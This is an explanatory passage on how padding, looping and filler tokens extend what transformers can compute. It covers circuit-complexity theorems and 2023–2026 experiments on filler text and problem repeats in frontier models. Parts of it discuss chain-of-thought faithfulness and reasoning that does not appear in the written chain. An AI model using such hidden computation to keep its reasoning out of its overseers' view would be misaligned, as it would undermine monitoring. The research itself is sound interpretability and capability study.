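These conjectures compare TC0 with larger classes. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of depth about log n can solve when each gate has at most two inputs. L contains the problems that a program can solve with about log n bits of memory, not counting the input. NL is the same except that the program may guess, and some sequence of guesses must lead to "yes" exactly when "yes" is the correct answer. TC0 lies inside NC1, NC1 inside L, L inside NL, and NL inside P, but each class might equal the next.

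| Problem | A padded fixed-depth model cannot solve it if |
|---|---|
| Combining shuffles of five objects | TC0 differs from NC1 |
| Evaluating a logical formula, such as (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0) | TC0 differs from NC1 |
| Deciding whether two towns are connected on a road map | TC0 differs from L |
| The same, with one-way roads | TC0 differs from NL |
| Evaluating a circuit of any depth | TC0 differs from P |

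Each problem in the table is complete for the class beside it, meaning that it belongs to the class and a simple procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. A padded fixed-depth model that could solve a complete problem could also do the translations, so it could solve the whole class. The claims lower in the table are safer because they would hold even if TC0 equaled NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal also list multiplying a long sequence of matrices and recognizing context-free languages, which include correctly nested brackets, as problems thought to lie outside TC0.

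The difficulty of the task depends on the number of cups. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that combining shuffles of five objects is complete for NC1. With four or fewer objects, threshold circuits of fixed depth can combine any number of shuffles, so a padded model can too, although the task looks just as sequential to a person following the cup.

These conjectures remain open, although AI systems answered many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on the night of October 6. One proves that programs with logarithmic memory gain nothing from random choices, but this doesn't determine whether threshold circuits can do everything such programs can. Fortnow added that none of the results brought an answer to P versus NP any closer.

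In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture that VP differs from VNP. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The proofs show that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. They do not separate TC0 from any of the classes in the table.

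Another result from November is a lower bound for ordinary Boolean circuits that test whether all the words in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the number of gates must grow faster than the length of the input. This bound on size doesn't rule out shallow circuits, which can still do the task by comparing all pairs of words, using a number of gates proportional to the square of the input length. Whether TC0 equals NC1, or even P, therefore still appears to be open in early December 2026.

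### Adding loops to the padding

If the number of rounds must grow with the input length, the number of layers has to grow too. Looping achieves this if the model repeats its block of layers more times on longer inputs.

TCᵈ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and depth at most a constant times (log n)ᵈ. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that models with polynomial padding and about (log n)ᵈ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. Together, TC⁰, TC¹, TC² and so on make up NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of log n.

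| Model | Loops or written steps for n = 1,024 | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding only | None | TC0 | Multiplying two numbers |
| Padding and log n loops | About 10 loops | TC1 | Combining shuffles, graph connectivity |
| Padding and (log n)² loops | About 100 loops | TC2 | Evaluating a circuit whose depth is about (log n)² |
| Padding and any fixed power of log n loops | Depends on the power | NC | Evaluating a circuit whose depth is a fixed power of log n |
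| Chain of thought with polynomially many steps | Often 1,024 or more steps | P | Evaluating a circuit of any depth |

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* extends this result to ordinary softmax attention and to constant precision. With constant precision, (log n)ᵈ loops give ACᵈ, which is defined like TCᵈ but without threshold gates. AND and OR gates can simulate a threshold gate with about log n extra layers, so a constant-precision model can make up for its lower precision by looping more. The union of the classes over all d is therefore NC at either precision.

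Graph connectivity uses both extra positions and layers. Suppose a model must determine whether a route connects two towns on a map of 100 towns. It starts with the pairs of towns joined by a single road. In each round, it combines pairs of routes that share an endpoint, which doubles the maximum length of the routes it has found. Seven rounds cover routes of up to 128 roads, which is enough because no route between 100 towns needs more than 99.

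In every round, the model must check each pair of towns with each possible town in the middle, a million checks in all. With one blank position per check, the model can do them all at the same time, and the loops provide the seven rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal take a construction for this problem from their earlier work that uses logarithmically many layers and padding that grows with the cube of the input length.

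### How the proof works

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a looped, padded Transformer can translate any problem in TCᵈ into one complete problem, and can solve that complete problem. This avoids having to design a separate Transformer for every problem in the class, which would be hard.

The padding contains one block of blanks for each symbol of the translated problem. The blocks work in parallel, each computing its own symbol from the original input and the symbol's number. The layers that solve the complete problem then read only the last position of each block, as though the translated text were their input. For example, when parity is translated into the cup problem, the third block would look up the third bit and produce a swap if it is 1.

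The proof starts with simple translations and uses them to reach more powerful ones:

1. A padded model with a fixed number of layers can solve everything in TC0. This includes every translation that a first-order formula can describe, meaning a logical formula without the phrase "for most".
2. Graph connectivity with one-way roads is complete for NL under these translations. With about log n loops, a padded model can solve graph connectivity, so it can solve every problem in NL.
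3. NL contains L, so the model can now also carry out any translation that a program with logarithmic memory can do. Under these more powerful translations, evaluating a given circuit of depth about (log n)ᵈ is complete for TCᵈ.
4. A model with about (log n)ᵈ loops can evaluate such a circuit, so it can solve every problem in TCᵈ.

The second step works because a program with little memory can be in only a limited number of states. For an input of about 1,000 symbols, twice the logarithm is 20 bits, which allows about a million memory settings. A state consists of the memory setting and which input symbol the program is reading. Each state can serve as a town on a map, with one-way roads to the states that may follow it. The program can answer "yes" exactly when a route leads from its starting state to an accepting one.

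The last step uses a block of only two layers. The input contains a string of bits and a description of a circuit, and each gate starts with the value "undefined". During each loop, the model fetches the values that feed into each gate and computes the gate's output if those values are available.

Merrill and Sabharwal give an example circuit with three input bits. One gate takes the OR of the second and third bits, another negates the third bit, and a final gate takes the majority of the first bit and those two results. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the first loop fills in the inputs, the second computes the OR as 1 and the negation as 0, and the third computes the majority of 1, 1 and 0, which is 1. A circuit with a hundred levels would need about a hundred loops of the same two layers, however many gates each level had.

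The circuit may be several times deeper than the number of loops, which depends on the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal deal with this by adding dummy gates to the circuit's description, which makes the text longer and so increases the number of loops. Squaring the text's length, for example, doubles the logarithm of that length, so a model with log n loops runs twice as many.

The proof in the other direction is shorter. A constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate one pass through the looped block, and stacking (log n)ᵈ copies of it gives a circuit in TCᵈ.

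The theorem also implies that, for d ≥ 1, the circuit class TCᵈ contains the same problems even if the program that designs the circuits may guess as well as compute. Merrill and Sabharwal note that it might seem suspicious to derive a result purely about circuits by studying Transformers, so they checked it with a simpler proof that doesn't involve Transformers.

### What written steps add

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates in a single line, and each gate needs the output of the one before. A model using chain of thought can write the 1,000 values in order. On an input of about that length, a padded model with log n loops would get only about 10 rounds, and one with (log n)² loops about 100. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If they are right, chain of thought can solve some problems that padded models cannot, even when the number of loops is allowed to grow as any fixed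 power of log n.

London and Kanade describe pause tokens as strictly less expressive than chain of thought. This claim depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from P at logarithmic precision, but holds without any conjecture at constant precision. A constant-precision model with pauses cannot compute parity at every length, while a model using chain of thought can do so by writing down the parity of the bits so far and updating it with each new bit.

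Merrill and Sabharwal treat padding as a chain of thought in which every token must be blank. This restriction limits which problems the model can solve, but it saves time. A 60-layer model that tracks a cup through 1,024 shuffles by writing down its position after each one must run about 61,000 layers in sequence. A looped model that combines the shuffles in a tree needs ten rounds, or 20 layers if each round takes two. For problems in NC, padding and looping together can therefore be much faster than written reasoning, if training finds a suitable method.

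### A hundred layers and a short problem

A real model has a maximum input length, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and a large enough lookup table can store all the answers. Every problem limited to those inputs therefore belongs to AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal use this in their proofs, where the model answers short inputs from a table and uses the general method only for longer ones.

Log n is also small compared with the depth of a large model. For an input of a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. If a model with 100 layers used one layer for each round of the tree, it would not run out of layers on the cup problem at any realistic length.

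A trained model probably needs several layers per round. The table below shows what 100 layers could achieve under different assumptions. It assumes that following the cup for one step takes as many layers as one round of the tree.

| Layers per step or round | Shuffles handled by following the cup | Shuffles handled by the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 5 | 32 |

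Blank positions could therefore let a model of fixed depth handle many more shuffles. If the model spends ten layers on each step, a parallel method could raise the number from 10 to 1,024.

The parallel method takes little computation for the cups because a cup can be in only five places. It would take far more for the earlier list of a million code words, and for questions that link facts stored in a model's weights. To find where a book's author was born, a model that worked on both steps at once would have to retrieve the birthplace of every author stored in its weights. For such questions, having too few layers could matter after only a few steps, although none of the theorems proves this for short inputs.

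The theorems also require a model to answer correctly for every input of every length, but a model can score 90% on a benchmark while failing on all the hardest cases.

An experiment meant to detect added depth should therefore use chains of facts with many possible intermediate answers. With only a few, such as five cups or the items in a short list in the prompt, blank positions could help a model handle longer chains without adding sequential steps.

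## Filler text and frontier models: from no effect in 2023 to gains in 2025

We can't tell from the theorems whether a row of dots helps a large commercial model. Researchers tested this on 2023 models and found almost no effect. At the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried it on newer models and found clear gains, even on questions that require chaining several facts.

### The tests of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that produces its answer. If the written words helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute with, meaningless tokens should help just as much, and the real reasoning could be missing from the text.

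"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tests in subjects such as science, algebra and logic. The study collected 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the chain with filler tokens, each a space and three full stops. The number of filler tokens ranged from zero to the length of the longest chain, in steps of five.

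Accuracy didn't rise on any of the tests. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly as the rows of dots got longer, perhaps because the model had never encountered such text in training. However, most of the tests left little room for improvement. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but on the other seven tests its effect ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.4. AQuA is therefore the most informative test, and the dots provided none of that benefit there.

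Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had models write the filler themselves. After three worked examples, a model had to count to some number or recite part of the alphabet before it answered. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on maths problems with filler, and they often lost count. For the older GPT-3 models, Sachan used 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and measured the probability they assigned to the right answer. This measure can reveal changes too small to alter the answer, but it showed no benefit either.

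GPT-4 was an exception. Its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose by about 10 points, and a slightly different prompt gave a similar result. The filler had no clear effect on three other tasks, including finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which Sachan had described as well suited to parallel work. The usual method is sequential. For 352 and 128, it divides 352 by 128 to get a remainder of 96, then 128 by 96 to get 32, then 96 by 32 to get 0, so the answer is 32. A model with enough blank positions could instead test one possible divisor at each position and pick the largest that divides both numbers. But this would take up to 128 positions, and the count in the sample prompt stops at 10.

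GPT-4 improved on word problems but showed no clear trend on divisors, which is strange because word problems look more sequential. A commenter suggested that the odd text might disrupt bad habits from GPT-4's later training, or send the problem to more capable parts of the network. Sachan doubted both explanations. In Greenblatt's tests two years later, filler did not improve GPT-4's results on two other sets of maths problems.

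### Making a model answer immediately

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes how Greenblatt kept newer models from reasoning in writing. Greenblatt told the models to give only a number, with no explanation, and showed them ten solved problems before the question. For Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to continue with the answer. Other models didn't allow this, so "Answer:" went at the end of the prompt instead.

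The filler came after the problem and was usually a sequence of numbers, such as "1 2 3" and so on up to 300. Because it was part of the prompt, the model processed it in the same forward pass as the problem and did not generate any of it.

In other runs, Greenblatt repeated the problem several times instead. The extra copies carry information about the problem, so they aren't strictly blank, but the model already has that information. They are also fixed in advance, so they add no sequential depth. They may have one advantage over counting, because every word in the second copy can attend to a complete statement of the problem, while each word in the first copy can attend only to the words before it.

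Greenblatt created two sets of problems. The first consists of 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, such as

(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68)))

where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The inner part gives −805, then −27, then 1,836. Subtracting this from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. The expression has six operations, of which five must happen in order. Only the calculation of 133 can take place at any time before the last step.

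The other set contains 907 competition problems, mostly easy ones from the American middle-school contest MATHCOUNTS and from Hungarian high-school contests. One is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). Better-known problem sets were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on them without reasoning, whether the problems were easy or hard, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

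### The effect of more filler

On the competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, a gain of about 53 problems. A test comparing results on the same problems with and without filler gave a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Filler counts up to | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
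| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | – |

Most of the gain came from the first 30 numbers. Going from 30 to 300 added only two points on the competition problems and one on arithmetic, and very long filler reduced the benefit.

Repeating the problem worked about equally well. Five copies raised accuracy on the competition problems to 51.2%. On arithmetic, accuracy was 46.2% with one copy, 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten.

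The kind of filler made little difference. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a standard dummy text, and 50% with repeated dots. Similar dots hadn't helped in 2023, so the change in results must come from the models or the problems rather than the filler.

Filler helped about twice as much on arithmetic as on the competition problems. Greenblatt notes that filler may help only with arithmetic, even in the competition problems, because problems that are hard for other reasons still usually end in a calculation that the model can get wrong.

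### Which models gained

Greenblatt tested filler on 17 models. The table shows the change in percentage points for 12 of them. For the competition problems, the settings were filler up to 300 or five copies of the problem. For arithmetic, they were filler up to 100 or ten copies.

| Model | Competition, filler | Competition, repeats | Arithmetic, filler | Arithmetic, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
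| Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.8 | +6.0 | +11.9 | +13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +7.0 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.3 | +5.1 | +6.7 | +8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +7.2 | +6.6 | −21.4 | +15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6.7 | +7.5 | +13.6 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.1 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
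| GPT-4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

The clear gains from filler are in the four larger Claude models and the two Gemini models. The small gains of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 on the competition problems have p-values of 0.049 and 0.031, and with 17 models a result or two like that could easily arise by chance. (On different tasks, *Reading Between the Dots* reports much larger gains for DeepSeek V3, and other tests in 2026 disagreed about how widespread the effect is.)

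Repeating the problem helped more models than filler did. The earliest model to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, whose accuracy on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9%. Greenblatt has no filler results for that model, so it isn't clear when filler began to help.

Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% with repeats. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, and in a companion study Greenblatt marked an answer wrong whenever the model returned any reasoning with it. Some amounts of filler made the Gemini models return reasoning much more often. If the arithmetic test used the same rule, the drop with filler may come from disqualified answers rather than worse calculation.

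### Changing what the prompt says about the filler

The standard prompt described the filler as giving the model "extra space to process the problem". A commenter asked whether this wording could explain the gain, since a model might in some sense try harder when the prompt suggests that the problem deserves more work. The commenter proposed describing the filler instead as a distraction that would help the model forget the problem. Greenblatt then tested several variants on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems, but left out the part about forgetting.

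| What the prompt says about the filler | Is there any filler? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 45.2% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8% |
| It gives extra space to process the problem | Yes, up to 300 | 51.1% |
| Nothing | Yes, up to 300 | 50.4% |
| It consists of "distractor tokens" | Yes, up to 300 | 51.1% |

Accuracy rose only when filler was present, regardless of how the prompt described it. When the prompt described filler that wasn't there, accuracy barely changed. This rules out the wording as the cause of the gain, at least for this model and these problems.

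The controls don't show what the model does with the added positions. A longer prompt might change how the model approaches a problem, even if the model computes nothing useful at the filler. *Reading Between the Dots* provides one piece of evidence against this explanation. Filler placed before the question didn't help the open-weight models, even though it made the prompt just as long. The models can't work on the question at those positions because they haven't read it yet.

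Greenblatt described the gains as a very basic form of meta-cognition, because the filler text doesn't indicate what the model should compute at those positions. Commenters objected that doing more operations in parallel doesn't require meta-cognition, and Greenblatt agreed that the term was probably too strong.

### Questions that chain facts together

Maths problems make it hard to separate the number of steps from the difficulty of each calculation. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, published in January 2026, Greenblatt used questions whose steps are mostly fact lookups. One two-hop question asks which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model must recall that Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the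 union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

A model can sometimes answer such questions without following the chain, by guessing a common answer or recalling a sentence that links the first fact to the last. Greenblatt therefore combined facts that rarely appear together and chose question types with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common final or intermediate answer would be correct less than 5% of the time.

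| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler up to 300 | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler up to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Filler text nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions and Opus 4's on two-hop questions. Repeating the question had a similar effect. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

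To stop Gemini from reasoning in writing, Greenblatt gave it 20 worked examples and supplied the start of its answer through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Gemini could in theory still have written out reasoning that OpenRouter didn't return. Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions support that estimate, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too. Opus 4's gain doesn't depend on this method.

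One harder question, from January 2023, is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Leo Gao predicted that month that language models would continue to have trouble combining facts without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered the question correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts.

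### More hops without more layers

A three-hop question seems sequential, because the model can't look up the state flower until it has identified the state. Filler adds no layers, so it must have helped Gemini 3 Pro use its existing layers better.

Three lookups are few compared with the dozens of layers in a large model. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 18% of the three-hop questions without filler, so if it got those right by following the chain, its layers can fit three lookups in a row. On the questions it missed, the early lookups may finish in too late a layer, and more parallel work could help them finish earlier.

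The same applies to arithmetic. The example expression has five operations in sequence, but multiplying 35 by 23 includes independent parts, such as 35 × 20 and 35 × 3. If separate positions compute these, the multiplication may take fewer layers, leaving more layers for the remaining steps. Greenblatt argues that filler can't remove the limit set by the number of layers but can help even with very sequential problems.

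A model could also prepare for several possible intermediate answers at once, as in the earlier example with 26 code words. There are only 50 US states, so 50 blank positions could each retrieve one state's flower while the model works out which state the question means.

Counting makes this particularly easy because most of these questions have a whole number as an intermediate step, such as an age or an atomic number, and a count to 300 contains nearly every number they might need. At the token "86", the model could retrieve radon before working out how old Tesla was when he died, so it would not be following a longer chain of steps. Using dots as filler would make the test cleaner because they don't supply these numbers. But the listed numbers can't be the whole explanation, since repeating the question worked about as well without them.

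A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested another possibility, that the model makes many unreliable attempts at the same question and then takes a kind of internal majority vote. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of finding the right answer, and the wrong answers are spread over dozens of alternatives. In 100 attempts, the right answer would get about 20 votes, and each wrong one only two or three. Every attempt could go through the full chain within the same layers, so the vote would raise accuracy without adding depth. However, all the attempts would use the same weights and the same question, so they might often make the same mistake. In 2023, Sachan similarly guessed that a model doing addition could repeat a noisy calculation and average out the errors. The blog reader also suggested that repetition might simply make the task more salient to the model.

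If these explanations are right, filler should also help when a question needs several independent facts. Greenblatt tested this by asking for sums, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Models were better at adding a given number of facts than at chaining the same number of lookups, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. Filler helped substantially with the sums. On a related set of two-fact sums, however, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only 2.3 points, from 86.7% to 89.0%, compared with 14 points on two-hop questions. Filler therefore doesn't always help more when the steps are independent, although a model that already gets 87% right has less room to improve.

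In another experiment, Greenblatt supplied a table of all possible answers for each hop, so that Opus 4.5 didn't have to recall any facts. With the question and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This makes it less likely that the model has too few layers for four hops. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each table row has its own positions in the prompt, where the model could look up the next step in advance.

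### Compared with written reasoning

Written reasoning helps far more than filler on the same problems. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, 51.0% with filler, and 45.2% with neither. The improvement from filler was about 13% of the improvement from reasoning. For the small models trained on 2SUM-Transform, a task designed to be solvable in parallel, dots had provided about 90% of the improvement that reasoning did.

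The gap is wider on questions that require chaining facts. Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of them correctly at every number of hops when it could reason in writing. Without reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which reached only 7% on three-hop questions even with filler.

Greenblatt also expressed the gains as a time horizon, the time a person would need for problems that a model solves half the time. For models that benefit, repeating the problem lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and filler has at most the same effect. (The human times are estimates by Opus 4.5 for a strong high-school competitor.)

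A factor of 1.3 is small compared with the progress between models. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) used 43 benchmarks and found that the horizon without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. At that rate, the gain from repeats equals about five months of progress. GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon on the same benchmarks at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with much better results on tasks that need sequential reasoning, including chained lookups.

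## Larger tests of 2026 that disagree about filler text

Greenblatt found that filler helped several large models with short maths problems and chained facts. Two larger studies from 2026 disagree about how far that result extends. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July) reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. *Think Fast* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June), which estimated no-CoT time horizons from 43 benchmarks, found practically no effect from filler in its pooled results.

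### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues used three tasks with 1,000 problems each. Models had to multiply two four-digit numbers, evaluate expressions with five to seven nested operations, or count the variables in a short piece of code. Four-digit multiplication was the right difficulty because most models solve more than 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning, and five-digit problems are too hard for them. They kept the questions short so that filler would add a lot to the computation.

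The 17 kinds of filler included number sequences (counting, primes, digits of pi), word lists (animals, fruits, US states) and repeated strings such as dots or the word "pause". Each kind used the same sequence for every question. The prompt usually contained ten solved examples, each with filler between its question and its answer. Where the API allowed it, the researchers also started the model's reply with the filler and the word "Answer:", as Greenblatt had.

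The comparison across models used counting from 1 to 100 as filler, about 200 tokens. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points when filler is added. It leaves out variable counting because Opus 4.5 and most other models already got nearly all of those problems right.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
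| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
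| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

(The asterisks mark models whose replies the researchers couldn't begin themselves.)

Most of these scores have a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so a change of less than about four points could easily be chance unless the model was already close to 100%. By that standard, none of the seven open-weight models gained on arithmetic. On multiplication, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5 clearly gained, and GLM-4.7 is borderline.

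Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler helps only if a model already has some ability at the task. This fits the open-weight models, most of which were very weak at nested arithmetic and much better at multiplication. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 solved 34.5% of the arithmetic problems without filler and gained nothing from it, while Sonnet 4.5 started lower, at 31.5%, and gained 8.7 points.

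### Why the 30-point gain is doubtful

The largest number in the table is probably an artefact. The researchers couldn't write the opening words of Opus 4.6's replies, so they could only instruct it to answer immediately. It wrote out its reasoning anyway in about 90% of its replies to arithmetic problems with filler, and they discarded those replies. A model is more likely to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard, so the remaining problems were easier than average. Judging by the margins of error, the score with filler is based on only about 80 of the 1,000 problems, and the score without filler on about 410.

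In tests on Opus 4.5, this bias was about ten points, nearly as large as the model's whole gain from filler. When the researchers let the model begin its own reply and discarded the 61% of replies that contained reasoning, accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. When they supplied the start of the answer, almost no replies contained reasoning, and accuracy was 57% to 58%.

The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 may have the same problem. GPT-5.5 reveals little in any case, since it solved nearly everything without filler.

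### Filler that helps only after examples

The content of the filler mattered somewhat for Opus 4.5, though it shouldn't matter much if filler worked purely by providing more positions. Almost every kind of filler helped, and none did harm. Counting helped most, while random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication.

Qwen3-235B was far more sensitive. In one set of multiplication tests, 13 of the 17 kinds of filler, including random numbers and digits of pi, lowered its accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples. With ten examples, all 17 raised it, by 2.1 points on average. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with ten.

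Some tokens may be easier to compute over than others, but that wouldn't explain why the order reverses when examples are added. Perhaps a row of random numbers before the answer disrupts a model that has never seen this format, and the examples show that the numbers don't matter. The examples also complicate the comparison between prompts with and without filler. With ten examples, the filler prompt contains eleven stretches of filler and the other contains none, so the prompts differ in their examples as well as in the space after the final question.

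Filler can even make a model stop following the format. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems, but it scored zero when the filler was a list of animals or fruits. It produced very long outputs rather than short answers like those in the examples. When the researchers mixed animal words into a Fibonacci sequence, making a quarter of the filler animal words was enough to lengthen the outputs until the server timed out. The best filler, the pure Fibonacci sequence, raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

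These collapses show that filler can change how a model approaches a task, quite apart from any calculation at the added positions. A smaller change of the same sort could raise accuracy. (The way a model is served matters too. The same Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter, nearly nine points more than on the researchers' hardware, and most of the gains from filler in the table are smaller than that.)

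### Filler that cannot see the question

Filler positions normally attend to the question, since it comes before them. Baherwani and colleagues changed Qwen3-235B's attention so that filler positions could attend only to filler. The positions after the filler, where the model produces its answer, could still attend to the filler and the question.

With no solved examples in the prompt, counting as filler raised the model's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the filler was cut off from everything before it. In another set of runs, with a baseline of 41.8%, accuracy was 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with filler cut off from the question.

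This means the filler positions in those runs can't compute anything about the question. The filler text is always the same, and each filler position can attend only to other filler. Its vectors in every layer are therefore the same for 4,217 × 3,806 as for 1,234 × 5,678, so they can't hold a partial product. The filler also can't improve the vectors at the question, because the question comes earlier and can't attend to it. The gain must arise at positions after the filler, which attend to both the question and the fixed filler vectors.

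It was important to block all the earlier text, not just the question, because chat models place a few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. These tokens can attend to the question, so filler that attended to them could pick up information about the question indirectly.

The test covers one model on one task, and the gains are small. In the first set of runs, the gain of 3.6 points is about 1.6 times its standard error, assuming the two scores are independent. The second set makes chance a less likely explanation. So does the probability the model gave the right answer, which rose by about the same factor whether or not the filler could attend to the question.

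Other experiments on Qwen3-235B had different results. For variable counting, a simple classifier was trained to predict the right answer from the average of the vectors across the filler. It was right up to 70% of the time when the filler was animal names, which raised the model's accuracy considerably, and about 55% of the time when the filler was Fibonacci numbers, which helped less. Chance was 20%. The filler must therefore have received information about the question, but the classifier can't show that the model used that information to answer.

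The researchers also replaced the vectors at the Fibonacci positions with those from a run with animal names, one layer at a time. Doing this at any layer from 0 to 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. They conclude that the benefit originates in early layers, but high recovery at the lowest layers is to be expected, because replacing the vectors there is nearly the same as replacing the words themselves. The decline at later layers is more informative. Recovery was 54% at layer 50 and slightly negative from layer 70 onwards, which suggests that the model had already extracted the useful information from the filler by then.

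### Attention shifts, positions and prompt cues

Vectors that never change can still affect an answer through attention. Attention weights sum to one, so every added token takes a share away from the others. Suppose a position gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that 20 dots are then added that together attract a tenth as much attention as the three words do. The weights of the words fall to about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.09, and the dots share the remaining 0.09. The new result is

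new output = 0.91 × old output + 0.09 × (the value carried by the dots)

Every word's contribution shrinks by the same proportion, and the dots add a nearly constant vector.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, proposed that this is why long rows of slashes can help. They argue that the shift leaves fewer internal values close to zero in the first layer's feed-forward network, and that this strengthens the signals for digits and operators. They also improved scores without the slashes by pushing near-zero values away from zero directly.

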